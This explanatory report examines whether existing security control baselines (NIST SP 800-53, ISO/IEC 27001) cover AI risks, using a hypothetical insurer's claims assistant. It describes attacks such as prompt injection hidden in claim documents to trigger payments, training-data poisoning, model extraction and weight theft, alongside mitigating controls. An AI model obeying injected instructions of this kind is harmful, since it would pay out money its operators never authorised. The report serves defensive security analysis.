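# Do existing security control baselines already cover most AI risks?

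## What a control baseline is and what it means to cover a risk

A security control is a safeguard that an organization uses to protect an information system and that an assessor can check. Examples include restricting who may open a file and keeping a backup at a second site. Most organizations choose their controls from published lists instead of writing their own. Two of the most widely used lists are Special Publication 800-53 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes security standards for the federal government, and ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard against which companies can be certified. Both took their present form before businesses commonly used large language models.

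An AI system is an information system. Its model is stored in files, runs on servers and serves users who log in with accounts, and ordinary controls apply to all of these. But it can also fail in ways that a database cannot. An attacker can hide an instruction in a letter that the model reads, or corrupt the examples it learns from. Some practitioners think organizations need only adapt their existing controls to such attacks, while others think they need new ones. Judging between these views requires defining "baseline", "cover" and "most", because people use these words in more than one sense.

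### One control taken apart

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), which practitioners call SP 800-53, is a control catalog, the full list of controls from which an organization chooses. NIST sorts the controls into 20 families with two-letter codes, such as Access Control (AC) and Supply Chain Risk Management (SR). One control in the System and Information Integrity (SI) family, SI-10 (information input validation), is short enough to show in full.

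Open Security Architecture's *SI-10 Information Input Validation* reprints the requirement, a single sentence under which the organization must "check the validity of the following information inputs", followed by a blank. NIST calls such a blank an organization-defined parameter, and the organization fills it with the inputs it intends to check. Controls differ a good deal in how much they leave open. In *Access Control (AC)*, a copy of that control family from FedRAMP, the US government program that authorizes cloud services, the account management control (AC-2) has ten blanks, several of them for deadlines, while the access enforcement control (AC-3) has none.

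A discussion follows the requirement and explains the control without adding to what the organization must do. The SI-10 discussion defines validation as comparing an input with a definition of its character set, length, numerical range and acceptable values. If a field takes numbers from 1 to 100, "387", "abc" and "%K%" all fail. This check works when somebody can write down the field's valid contents in advance. That isn't possible for a customer's letter to an insurance company, and much of the argument about AI and existing controls depends on cases like that one.

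A control may also have enhancements, numbered additions that strengthen it. For example, SI-10(5) restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. According to STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, the least-privilege control, AC-6, limits users, and processes acting for them, to the access their tasks require. Its enhancement AC-6(2) requires people with access to sensitive functions to use an ordinary account for their other work. The enhancement again leaves a blank for which functions count as sensitive, but FedRAMP's *Access Control* fills it in for the organization with "all security functions".

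FedRAMP's *Full Rev5 Control Reference* counts 1,014 active controls and enhancements in release 5.2.0, which NIST issued in August 2025. Four families (system and communications protection, access control, acquisition, and system integrity) contain 480 of them. No family is specific to AI, but NIST sometimes reorganizes the families. In the 2020 revision, it moved controls on suppliers and counterfeit components from the acquisition family to a new one for supply chain risk.

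### From impact level to baseline

No organization implements all 1,014 controls in the catalog, so a baseline preselects a set of them as a starting point. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), or SP 800-53B, defines three security baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and one privacy baseline. Federal agencies must implement a minimum set of controls from the catalog, while private companies can choose whether to use the baselines.

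The choice among the three depends on NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, a 2004 standard better known as FIPS 199. It sets out three objectives. Confidentiality means keeping information from people without authorization to see it, integrity means guarding it against improper modification or destruction, and availability means timely and reliable access to it. For each objective the organization estimates how much harm a loss would do to its operations, its assets or individuals. A limited adverse effect rates as low, a serious one as moderate, and a severe or catastrophic one as high. The result is a short expression:

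Security category = {(confidentiality, moderate), (integrity, moderate), (availability, low)}

A system's overall level is the highest of the three values, so the system above is a moderate-impact system. NIST calls this the high-water mark. Its reason is that the objectives depend on one another, so an attacker who compromises one can usually go on to damage the others.

This procedure measures how bad a loss would be, not how an attacker might cause it. Two systems with the same stakes therefore start from the same baseline, even if only one contains a language model. Anything specific to the technology has to be considered in a later step.

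According to cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map*, an independent count, the low baseline contains 149 controls and enhancements, the moderate baseline 287 and the high baseline 370. Secureframe, a vendor of compliance software, gives the same total for the moderate baseline, which is about 28 percent of the catalog. The moderate baseline includes SI-10 and AC-6 but not SI-10(5), which is in none of the three baselines. NIST does not automatically add new catalog entries to the baselines. In August 2025, it added one control and two enhancements to the catalog but did not change the baselines (NIST, 2025), so an organization that implements only the moderate baseline will not have these additions.

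NIST designed the baselines in SP 800-53B for particular conditions. It assumes general-purpose systems on a network, with several users, information that stays useful for days or weeks, and an organization with the means to implement the controls. The baselines do not address some other conditions, including insider threats and advanced persistent threats, meaning capable attackers who establish themselves in a network and stay there. NIST expects organizations facing either threat to need further controls from the catalog. So a baseline can fall short against a well-resourced thief or a disloyal employee for reasons unrelated to AI.

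Tailoring means adapting the baseline to a particular system. An organization fills in the parameters, decides which parts of the system each control applies to, substitutes a compensating control where the original does not fit, and adds controls or enhancements that the baseline lacks. It may also remove controls, but it has to account for every control in the baseline, record its reasons for each removal in the security plan, and have the responsible officials approve them.

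When many organizations run the same kind of system, somebody can do this work once and publish the result as an overlay. Under NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, whoever writes an overlay may select controls, modify them, supplement them with guidance and set parameter values. NIST (2026) is drafting overlays for AI systems and assumes that the moderate baseline is already implemented.

### How ISO/IEC 27001 differs

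ISO/IEC 27001 has no impact levels and no preselected baseline. An organization first sets its criteria for assessing and accepting risk. It then identifies the risks to its information, rates their likelihood and consequences, and determines which controls it needs to treat them. It may take those controls from any source or design its own. After choosing them, it checks for missing necessary controls against Annex A, a reference list that in the 2022 edition contains 93 organizational, people, physical and technological controls. It then produces a statement of applicability that lists the necessary controls, the reasons for including them, whether they have been implemented, and the reasons for excluding any Annex A controls.

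Anyone can look up in SP 800-53B whether a given control is in the moderate baseline. Under ISO/IEC 27001, the answer depends on the organization's own risk assessment, and therefore on whether someone there knows about the attack. A company that considers corrupted training data can choose or design its own control against it and still comply with the standard. If the company never considers that risk, it may choose no control, and its statement of applicability can still look complete because the comparison with Annex A only reveals missing controls that Annex A lists.

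### An insurer's claims assistant

To illustrate the attacks and controls, this report uses a hypothetical insurer that receives claims for damaged cars and homes, each with photographs, repair estimates, letters and sometimes medical reports. The insurer builds a claims assistant around a language model, a program that produces text by applying a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, to the text it receives. During training, a developer repeatedly adjusts the weights using a body of examples called the training data. Running the finished model on a new input is called inference.

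The insurer downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and fine-tunes it, which means continuing its training on the insurer's own past claims. Every few months the insurer fine-tunes the model again on recently settled cases. At inference, the assistant reads the policy and the claim documents, drafts a decision and can use a payment tool to pay a claimant up to $2,000 per claim without human approval. An employee handles larger payments. The assistant is an AI agent, though a modest one, because the model plans steps and acts through a tool.

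The assistant as a whole fits the general picture in *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide to attacks on AI systems, published by Japan's AI Safety Institute. The guide defines an AI system as an information system with AI models among its components. It divides the system into a training environment and an operation environment, with data from daily use flowing back into training. A document that an outsider sends the insurer can thus reach the model when the assistant reads it, and perhaps again months later, when the settled claim becomes training data.

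Under FIPS 199, the insurer might rate confidentiality as moderate because of the medical reports, integrity as moderate because of the payments, and availability as low because employees can process claims by hand for a few days. These ratings would make the system moderate-impact. As a private company, the insurer adopts the moderate baseline by choice.

### The attacks

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (AI 100-2 E2025) sorts attacks first by whether the target is predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies, or generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. It then sorts them by the attacker's goal, which may be to disrupt the system, corrupt its results, extract private information, misuse the system, or compromise its supply chain. The table below groups the entries by technique instead. Its last column gives the number of NIST identifiers in each group,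 based on Kiribuchi and colleagues' comparison of the taxonomy with their own list.

| Attack class | What the attacker does | In the claims assistant | NIST identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning, including backdoors | Corrupts training data or a model so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants, sometimes only when a chosen trigger appears | Submits small claims that later enter the fine-tuning data | 8 |
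| Evasion | Alters an input so that the deployed model misjudges it | Edits a photograph so that old damage passes for new | 2 |
| Energy-latency attack | Sends inputs that demand unusual amounts of computation | Uploads documents that tie up the assistant for hours | 1 |
| Model extraction | Reproduces a model, or learns its parameters, from its answers | Sends thousands of test claims and trains a copy on the decisions | 1 |
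| Extraction or inference of training data | Recovers training records, or learns facts about them, from the model's behavior | Gets the model to repeat a past claimant's medical details | 4 |
| Prompt injection and its results | Supplies text that the model follows as an instruction, directly or inside a document | Hides an order to approve payment in a repair estimate | 6 |

Kiribuchi and colleagues group jailbreaks, in which a user's input gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, with prompt injection. They also list attacks that they did not find in NIST's taxonomy, such as malicious code inside a model file and adversarial fine-tuning, in which an attacker changes a model's behavior through further training. None of the identifiers in the comparison covers the straightforward attack of breaking into a server and copying the weights. A taxonomy of attacks on machine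 learning is therefore narrower than a list of an AI system's security risks.

Some well-known AI failures fall outside security baselines. For example, the assistant might tend to doubt claims from poorer districts, or misread an exclusion in a policy and confidently reject a valid claim. Both failures can do serious harm, but neither fits NIST's description of information security as protection against unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. In both cases, the model gives a wrong answer to an authorized user from unaltered data. The lack of an attacker doesn't fully explain why these failures are excluded, since the baselines also deal with accidents, for instance through contingency planning for outages. Organizations manage bias and error through other means, such as quality testing and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It would be odd to fault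 an access-control catalog for failing to prevent them, or to claim that it covers most AI risks if they are included in the total.

### Four questions about coverage

When someone states that a control covers an attack, the statement can mean at least four things:

1. Does the control's wording reach the attack?
2. Is that control in the baseline?
3. Does implementing it reduce the attack?
4. Can an assessor verify that it does?

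The wording of SI-10 easily covers the repair estimate with the hidden order to pay, because the insurer can write "all uploaded claim documents" into the control's blank. SI-10 is also in the moderate baseline. It is much less clear whether the control reduces the risk of the attack. The estimate will pass checks on file type, length and character set, because the hidden order consists of ordinary words in an ordinary document. To stop the attack, the insurer needs a way to tell instructions from descriptions, and how well such methods work has to be tested by experiment.

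A filter for hidden instructions is also harder to verify than a check on a field's values. Under NIST's assessment procedures, published in a companion volume, SP 800-53A, assessors examine documents, interview staff and test mechanisms. An assessor can test whether a field rejects "387" by typing it in. The filter has no comparable list of invalid inputs, so the assessor would have to attack it many times, in many ways, and report how often it failed. Even then, an attacker might try something the assessor had not.

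These questions are worth separating because a failure at each one calls for a different remedy. If no existing control covers an attack in its wording, somebody has to write a new control. If such a control exists but the baseline omits it, an overlay can add it. If organizations implement the control faithfully and the attack still succeeds, they need a technique that works, which neither better wording nor a new control family repeating the same requirement will provide. If the technique works but assessors cannot tell, they need test methods. People on both sides of the dispute may be right about different questions, since advocates of existing controls are often thinking about whether the wording covers an attack, while critics are often thinking about whether the controls stop it.

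Controls also vary in how much they reduce the risk of an attack. The risk that remains with the controls in place is the residual risk, and an organization may reasonably accept some of it. In this sense, a control covers a risk if it brings the residual risk down to a level the organization would knowingly accept, even if it does not stop every attempt.

Much of the published evidence on coverage consists of crosswalks, tables that match the items of one framework to the controls of another, or match attacks to controls. A crosswalk usually shows only whether a control's wording covers the item or attack matched to it. NIST publishes crosswalks from SP 800-53 to ISO/IEC 27001 and other frameworks, but warns readers not to infer equivalence from them because the matches are not always one-to-one and the analysis can be subjective.

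Whether a baseline covers a risk also depends on where the baseline ends and the catalog begins. Tailoring allows an organization to add any control in the catalog, and an overlay can rewrite a control's language. If all of that counts as "the existing baseline", the claim of coverage is hard to refute, because almost any safeguard will fit somewhere among 1,014 entries with blanks in them. The stricter reading counts only the 287 items of the moderate baseline as published and treats anything added afterward as evidence that the baseline alone was not enough.

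### Three ways to count "most"

Even when people agree on whether existing controls cover each attack, the overall coverage figure depends on what they count. The simplest method is to count types of attack, but the result then depends on whose list is used. Kiribuchi and colleagues count prompt injection as one of eleven major attacks. In their comparison with NIST's taxonomy, prompt injection and its consequences take up six of 22 identifiers. If existing controls stopped everything except prompt injection, coverage would be 91 percent on their list and 73 percent on NIST's, though security would be the same. Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that NIST's entries overlap because the taxonomy lists the same technique separately under each objective. Model poisoning, for example, has three identifiers.

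Counting recorded incidents gives more weight to what attackers actually do. An organization whose breaches nearly all begin with stolen passwords has good reason to address password theft first. But records overrepresent attacks that somebody notices and has a reason to report. If a competitor copies a model through ordinary-looking queries, the owner may not recognize it as an incident. Records also lag behind the technology, since attacks on payment agents cannot appear until companies let agents make payments.

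The measure closest to what an insurer cares about is expected harm. For each attack, multiply the number of successes expected in a year without controls, *p*, by the average loss, *L*. If *r* is the fraction of that expected loss which the controls remove, then

coverage = Σ(*r* × *p* × *L*) / Σ(*p* × *L*)

where the sums run over all attacks. The trouble is that for new attacks hardly anyone knows *p*, and *L* depends on what the organization has allowed the system to do.

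Coverage measured by number of incidents can differ widely from coverage measured by expected harm. In an invented example, an insurer without controls would suffer nine account thefts a year at $5,000 each, and one prompt injection campaign that extracts 300 payments of $2,000. The thefts would cost $45,000 and the campaign $600,000. Controls that stop every theft but have no effect on the campaign cover 90 percent of the incidents and 7 percent of the expected harm. If the insurer adds a rule, enforced outside the model, that freezes automatic payments once they total $20,000 until an employee reviews them, the injection still succeeds, but the loss from it falls to $20,000 and coverage by expected harm rises to about 97 percent.

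## The case for tailoring existing controls to AI

The payment freeze in that example needs no new kind of control. It limits what a program may do until a person has checked, and the insurer could include it in its security plan under access enforcement (AC-3), which is in the moderate baseline. Supporters of tailoring expect most AI security safeguards to fit under existing catalog entries in the same way, although working out how a model can fail still takes careful thought.

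### The steps of the argument

Supporters point out that most of an AI system is ordinary computing. In explaining its plan to write overlays for AI, NIST says the security of AI systems is closely tied to that of the infrastructure they run on. A thief who logs in with an administrator's stolen password can copy the claims assistant's weights as easily as a customer database, and the same defenses protect both. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a public call for comments, lists flaws in authentication and memory management among the risks that agents share with other software.

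This is less true of the largest installations. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a 2026 NIST draft on AI data centers warns that the scale of AI workloads creates routes of attack that frameworks for enterprise IT may not fully address. This is a small problem for the insurer, which runs one downloaded model on a few servers, but it may be a large one for the company that trained the model.

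Control texts also rarely name a technology. For instance, a model that calls a payment tool is one of the processes that AC-6 already limits. NIST says it designed its Risk Management Framework, a seven-step procedure for selecting, assessing and monitoring a system's controls, to work for any type of information system without modification. A few entries in the catalog even look as if they were written with machine learning in mind. Two of them date from the 2020 revision. SI-19(6) calls for differential privacy, a technique that adds calculated random noise so that results reveal very little about any one person, and SR-4 calls for records of where components came from.

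Every organization already tailors its baseline, so doing so for AI requires no exception to the rules. NIST's guide to operational technology, SP 800-82, provides a precedent with its overlay for the computers that run factories and power plants. An office computer should lock its screen after a few idle minutes. In a control room, a locked screen could delay an operator's response to an alarm, so a plant may leave the screen unlocked and restrict who can enter the room. FedRAMP provides a similar precedent for cloud services by filling in values that the controls leave blank.

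Success in power plants is good evidence that the catalog's wording can be adapted to unfamiliar systems, but weak evidence that the adapted controls will stop unfamiliar attacks. Engineers already knew how to lock a screen or restrict an account, and they needed a decision about when to do it and who was responsible. For some attacks on a model, nobody yet has a reliable safeguard, and an overlay cannot supply one.

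A separate regime for AI would also duplicate work. Mondaq notes that federal contractors and cloud providers under FedRAMP must already implement SP 800-53. A second catalog would make them document the same server's access lists, logs and backups twice, and reconcile the two sets whenever either changed. This is a good reason not to build a second framework, but it doesn't rule out adding an AI control family to SP 800-53 itself, because the new controls would go through the same security plan and assessment as the other 1,014.

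### Tailoring in practice

NIST launched its overlay project in August 2025 with a concept paper (NIST, 2025). In January 2026 it followed with an annotated outline of one overlay, for organizations that use and fine-tune predictive AI. The outline covers a company that predicts from sensor readings which machines will fail and an employer that scores job applicants from their resumes. In both cases the organization later updates the model with the actual outcomes, much as the insurer retrains its assistant on settled claims.

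NIST builds the overlay in three steps. It maps the attacks in its taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53, marks which of those controls the moderate baseline already contains, and then tailors the controls to the use. NIST worked out eleven controls as examples:

| Control | In the moderate baseline | Subject of the added discussion |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Yes | Access rights for people, services, models and training pipelines |
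| CM-2, baseline configuration | Yes | Machine learning libraries, model architectures and data pipelines as parts of the recorded configuration |
| CM-4, impact analyses | Yes | Small configuration changes that alter how the model behaves |
| RA-5, vulnerability monitoring and scanning | Yes | Components that ordinary scans may leave out |
| SI-4(2), automated tools for real-time analysis | Yes | Signs that someone is poisoning, evading or extracting the model |
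| SA-11(2), threat modeling and vulnerability analyses | No | Weaknesses in the model, its data sets and its tools |
| SA-15(1), quality metrics | No | Measures a model should meet before deployment |
| SA-15(8), reuse of threat and vulnerability information | No | Lessons from earlier deployments |
| SC-5(3), denial-of-service detection and monitoring | No | Uncontrolled queries and activity outside known limits |
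| SC-7(10), prevention of exfiltration | No | Leaks about the model and its training data through ordinary use |
| SI-3(8), detection of unauthorized commands | No | Commands that someone submits as data |

Five of the eleven controls are in the moderate baseline. All eleven get new discussion text, but none of their requirements change. Only RA-5 also gets a recommended parameter value.

NIST found an existing catalog entry for each purpose and did not have to reword any of them. But a company that implemented exactly the baseline's 287 items would lack the six enhancements. For example, the baseline includes SC-7, the general control on guarding the network boundary, but not SC-7(10), under which NIST would have the organization test whether outsiders can extract training data from the model.

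The fraction is weak evidence because NIST calls the eleven examples illustrative and names 48 more controls for possible inclusion, without tailoring them. NIST also assumed the moderate baseline and looked for what else was needed, which favors controls outside it. The examples do show that NIST saw reason to add to that baseline.

The added discussion text creates no obligations, so an organization that adopted the overlay would take on six new requirements but have no new obligations under AC-6. The overlay's binding effect comes mostly from NIST's choice of controls rather than from what it writes about them. NIST offers the overlays as voluntary guidance, so even that effect depends on whether an organization adopts them.

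NIST has not concluded that the catalog is sufficient. In the same outline, it asked reviewers to point out gaps, including any new controls or enhancements that SP 800-53 lacks. It also asked whether the moderate baseline was the right assumption.

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, had already tried a broader version of the exercise. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-AI*, started from ATLAS, MITRE's public knowledge base of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. They divided an AI system into four elements:

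- the environment, meaning infrastructure, networks, computing and storage
- the AI platform, meaning the operating system, application and AI software
- the AI model
- the AI data, used to train and tune the model

They then drew up a table of 40 threats. For each threat, they describe the concern and list the relevant controls under each element it affects. To prevent the loss of a model, for instance, they list access enforcement, least privilege and least functionality (CM-7) among the controls on the environment, and add event logging for the platform and the model. Dividing the system this way helps because the same control can require different work on different elements. For example, applying least privilege involves limiting who may log in to a server and who may change training examples.

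The table also has an entry for the residual risk of each threat, and these entries vary widely. Kressel and colleagues expect little residual risk from attacks on the power supply if the organization plans properly, but they see a limit to how effective controls against prompt injection can be. The table therefore supports tailoring as a way to organize the work, while recording where they expect the tailored controls to fall short for each threat.

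They identify 100 controls as potentially affected by AI. A count of their list gives 54 that apply only to the environment and the platform, and 46 that apply to the model or its data. More than half of the list therefore concerns the ordinary computing around the model, as supporters of tailoring would predict. They mark 78 of the controls as in the moderate baseline, seven as only in the high baseline, and 15 as in none.

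That 78 percent differs from NIST's five out of eleven mostly because the two groups set out to list different things. Kressel and colleagues listed every control that matters to an AI system, and 89 of their entries are base controls. NIST assumed the base controls were in place and concentrated on supplements, so seven of its eleven examples are enhancements. For network boundaries, for example, Kressel and colleagues list the base control SC-7, while NIST lists the enhancement SC-7(10). Most of the relevant controls are already in the baseline, but it needs additions before it deals with attacks on the model.

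Only 19 of the 59 entries in NIST's outline, counting both worked examples and further candidates, appear among the 100 in *SAFE-AI*. The lists differ partly because one sometimes names a base control where the other names an enhancement, and partly because NIST's outline covers predictive AI while *SAFE-AI* covers AI of all kinds. Still, two informed groups chose rather different controls from the same catalog, and an organization tailoring on its own would probably produce yet another list.

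Kressel and colleagues made their method easy to adopt. They add to three steps of the Risk Management Framework (prepare, select and assess) and leave the other four largely alone. In the prepare step they change four of eighteen tasks, including one to bring in people who know AI. Assessors keep their usual procedures and receive extra interview questions with expected answers. If the insurer rented a model from a cloud provider instead of running its own, it would also have to decide which part of each control the provider performs. Kressel and colleagues expect most controls on AI services to be shared this way, so listing the applicable controls would leave further work to do.

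### Whether general wording helps an implementer

A control may fit an attack only because its text is general enough to fit any attack. Such a match is of little use because the text doesn't tell an engineer what to build. NIST's outline for predictive AI provides a way to test this objection, because NIST tried to make general controls specific there.

The new text for AC-6 works well. NIST suggests that organizations give training pipelines, inference services and monitoring agents their own identities, and limit each service account to particular data sets, model files and computing resources. To follow this advice, the insurer would create separate accounts for three programs that it might otherwise run under one. The fine-tuning job could read settled claims and write new weights, but not reach the payment tool. The running assistant could use the payment tool, but not alter its own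 weights. The monitoring program could read the logs of both and change nothing. An engineer could set this up in a few days, and an assessor could check it by trying to make a payment from the fine-tuning account.

The text for RA-5 is less useful. NIST notes that predictive AI has a different attack surface from ordinary IT, and says organizations should consider how to adapt their scanning to machine learning frameworks, specialized libraries and model artifacts. From this, the engineer learns which components to scan, but not what a scanner should look for in a file of weights or whether any scanner could find it. The recommended parameter is only partly helpful. It calls for scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at "organization-defined intervals", so organizations must still choose the interval themselves.

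For SI-4(2), NIST describes automated methods that identify attempts to poison or evade the model but doesn't name any. For repeated failed logins, by contrast, the system already records the exact event that should raise an alarm. If no equally clear signal exists for a poisoned training example, the insurer could comply by buying a monitoring product and setting some thresholds, without knowing how many attacks the product would miss.

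A control catalog can reasonably be general, because it has to outlast particular products and the detail can go into parameters, security plans or assessment procedures. Kressel and colleagues put that detail into their interview questions. CCC and CRA (2026), two organizations of computing researchers, ask NIST to be similarly specific about the phrase "human-in-the-loop". For AI coding agents, they want guidance that names accountable roles, such as a security reviewer, and sets points at which someone must approve the agent's work. The insurer could do the same for its assistant. Almost any arrangement would satisfy "A human oversees payments". If the control instead reads "An employee approves every payment above $2,000 before it leaves the account", an assessor can pull fifty payments and fail the control if approvals are missing.

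The objection therefore applies to much of the existing text but not to tailoring itself. Where engineers know a working technique, as they do for separating accounts, vague wording is a drafting problem that tailoring can fix. NIST's discussion says that organizations "consider" separate identities, and the insurer would only have to turn that suggestion into a requirement.

Where no reliable technique exists, more precise wording can make matters worse by directing people to one that fails. NIST's text for SI-3(8) recommends checking submitted data for system commands, much as programs check for SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form. Software can check for database commands because they follow a formal grammar. The advice may be reasonable for sensor readings, but it would not work for the insurer's letters, where a hidden order to pay follows no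 such grammar. NIST plans separate overlays for different types of AI, which should reduce the risk that people copy guidance from one type to another.

### What respondents told NIST

In its January 2026 request for information, NIST asked the public which cybersecurity guidelines were most relevant to AI agents, what hindered their use, and whether some existing practices might be inappropriate for agents. It accepted comments until March 9.

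Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) summarize the replies for NIST in report AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*. Commenters widely agreed that agents present novel security threats and that concerns about them are holding back adoption. They also widely agreed that fundamental cybersecurity principles and practices remain relevant but need adaptation to deal with agents satisfactorily.

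Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) report the same pattern in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a Technology Policy Institute digest. They count more than 80 substantive comments, and the most common position was to extend existing frameworks instead of building a new regime. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, were among those who wanted agent-specific overlays or profiles added to SP 800-53 and other NIST publications. But commenters treated agents as different in kind from traditional software and chatbots, because agents combine unpredictable reasoning with delegated authority, lasting memory and long chains of action at machine speed.

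These positions are compatible because an established control can be the best response to a new threat. The controls that commenters recommended most often were least privilege, isolation and monitoring while the agent runs, all of which are in SP 800-53. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, combines the two views. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's summary of its filing, the coalition calls agentic AI an evolution rather than a new paradigm and asks NIST to build on established standards, but it also describes where agents break traditional assumptions, for example by chaining actions across systems that different parties control. In *Agent Security RFI*, their filing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Egan and Withers also consider many of the underlying security questions familiar.

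The commenters' agreement that agents pose novel risks is weaker evidence than it looks, because NIST had asked them for such risks. It wrote that the request would focus on novel risks from machine learning models and set aside those shared with other software, and its first question was about threats unique to agents. The commenters' preference for extending existing practices is stronger evidence, since NIST had openly invited them to say where those practices did not fit.

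Commenters also had reasons besides security to prefer familiar frameworks. Many are companies that have already paid to comply with them or that sell products to others who must. Trade associations asked for voluntary, non-prescriptive guidance, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' wish for practices specific enough to test. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect that a NIST standard would not stay voluntary in practice, because courts, insurers and government buyers would come to treat it as the measure of reasonable care. The comments are good evidence of what organizations would find workable, but much weaker evidence of whether extended controls would stop an attack. Several commenters argued that defenses inside the model are insufficient and that at least one layer of enforcement should operate outside it by fixed rules.

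"Extend" can also mean much more than adding a note to a control. Wallsten and Oh Lam found broad agreement that NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63, are the right foundation for identifying agents but are incomplete. Anthropic and Microsoft both said that existing definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorized agent that causes harm. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST has since acknowledged that response procedures for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, but it still plans to update its existing incident guidance, SP 800-61, with a possible second part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile likewise adds AI priorities to the existing Cybersecurity Framework without replacing it, according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity,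 Solicits Public Comment*.

Some commenters wanted a larger change. The Computing Community Consortium's *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the computing researchers' filing, calls for a fundamental shift away from adding security after an application has been designed or deployed. This would change how developers work more than it would change the catalog, which already contains a control on security engineering principles (SA-8). But an organization that buys a finished model cannot redesign it, so the catalog mainly offers it controls on choosing suppliers and limiting what the model can reach.

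### Where the overlay project stands

NIST had hoped to publish a draft of its first overlay early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. Instead, it published the January outline, which set a new schedule. NIST planned to issue drafts of NISTIR 8605, on the overall method, and NISTIR 8605A, on predictive AI, by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June 2026. Volumes on generative AI, AI developers and agents would follow, and NIST would finalize the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

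NIST last updated its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on October 20, 2026. The page has no draft of NISTIR 8605, and its latest overlay text is still the January outline. The October update announced that Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) had become Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), because a September 29 executive order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST left its earlier documents unaltered and still lists five use cases, so the new name does not change which controls apply to a system.

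The missing drafts matter more for the insurer because its claims assistant falls under the planned volumes on generative AI and agents, and the project page has no worked controls for either. The insurer can use the predictive outline's advice on separate accounts and consult the table in *SAFE-AI*, but it has to choose and write its own additions to the moderate baseline.

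## Stolen weights, malicious model files and exposed servers

The moderate baseline should help the insurer most against attacks that predate language models, such as stealing valuable files, hiding malicious code in downloads and exploiting servers that administrators left open by mistake. The table lists the main controls against these attacks and the lowest SP 800-53B baseline that includes each one.

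| Control | What the organization must do | Lowest baseline |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3, access enforcement | Enforce the permissions it has approved | Low |
| AC-6, least privilege | Limit access to what each task requires | Moderate |
| SC-28(1), cryptographic protection at rest | Encrypt the stored information it specifies | Moderate |
| SC-7, boundary protection | Monitor and control traffic at the network's edge | Low |
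| SC-7(5), deny by default | Block network traffic unless a rule allows it | Moderate |
| CM-7(5), authorized software | Run only programs on an approved list | Moderate |
| SI-7, integrity | Detect unauthorized changes to software and information | Moderate |
| SR-11, component authenticity | Detect counterfeit components and keep them out | Low |
| RA-5, vulnerability scanning | Scan for known weaknesses and fix them | Low |
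| SI-7(15), code authentication | Authenticate software cryptographically before installing it | High |
| SC-7(10), prevention of exfiltration | Stop information from leaving, and test this | None |
| AC-3(2), dual authorization | Require two people to approve chosen actions | None |

Nine of the twelve are in the moderate baseline. How well they work varies with the attack and with the attacker's resources.

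### Copying the weights from storage

Suppose an intruder tricks one of the insurer's engineers into typing her password on a fake login page. He logs in to the storage server, finds the weights and copies them to a rented machine. A model with eight billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, which he can copy in about two minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second.

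The original model is free to download, and RAND, a US policy research organization, points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that guarding particular copies of a public model has no value. But the insurer has fine-tuned its copy on past claims. Kressel and colleagues advise that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, its owner must assume that the information is now part of it. The insurer should therefore protect the weights as carefully as the medical reports in its claim files.

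The controls apply to this attack without rewording. AC-3 and AC-6 cover any file, and the insurer can write "model weights" into the blank in SC-28(1). All three baselines also require multifactor authentication, so a password alone should not get the intruder in. If he gets in anyway, least privilege limits what he can reach. For example, an engineer who edits the assistant's instructions doesn't need to read the weights, so her account should not have permission to read them.

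Encryption at rest protects the weights on a stolen disk or backup, because the thief doesn't have the key. But the inference server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who takes over that server can get them in readable form. Storing the keys in a separate system makes the keys harder to steal, but it doesn't prevent this, because the server still needs to use them.

An assessor can test these permissions by logging in with an ordinary account and trying to open the file. Confirming that no other copies exist is harder. Each round of fine-tuning produces a new version, and someone may have copied an old one to another machine for a test. RAND lists less secure copies as one way around an otherwise good defense. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, says that AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops.

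When RAND published its report, it knew of one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Meta and Mistral had each shared their model with selected outsiders before it leaked, so tighter controls on access to the companies' own storage would probably not have prevented the leaks.

In a case from April 2026 that began more like the attack on the insurer, a group of unauthorized users reached Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they used the credentials of someone who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and located the model partly by using details from a breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mercor breach to LiteLLM, a compromised open-source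 tool.

The reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights, and Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment. According to these reports, the failure was in controlling who used the contractor's login. The moderate baseline addresses this with its controls on account management (AC-2) and external systems (AC-20). RAND includes a ban on account sharing in the lowest of its five security levels.

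### Model files that run code

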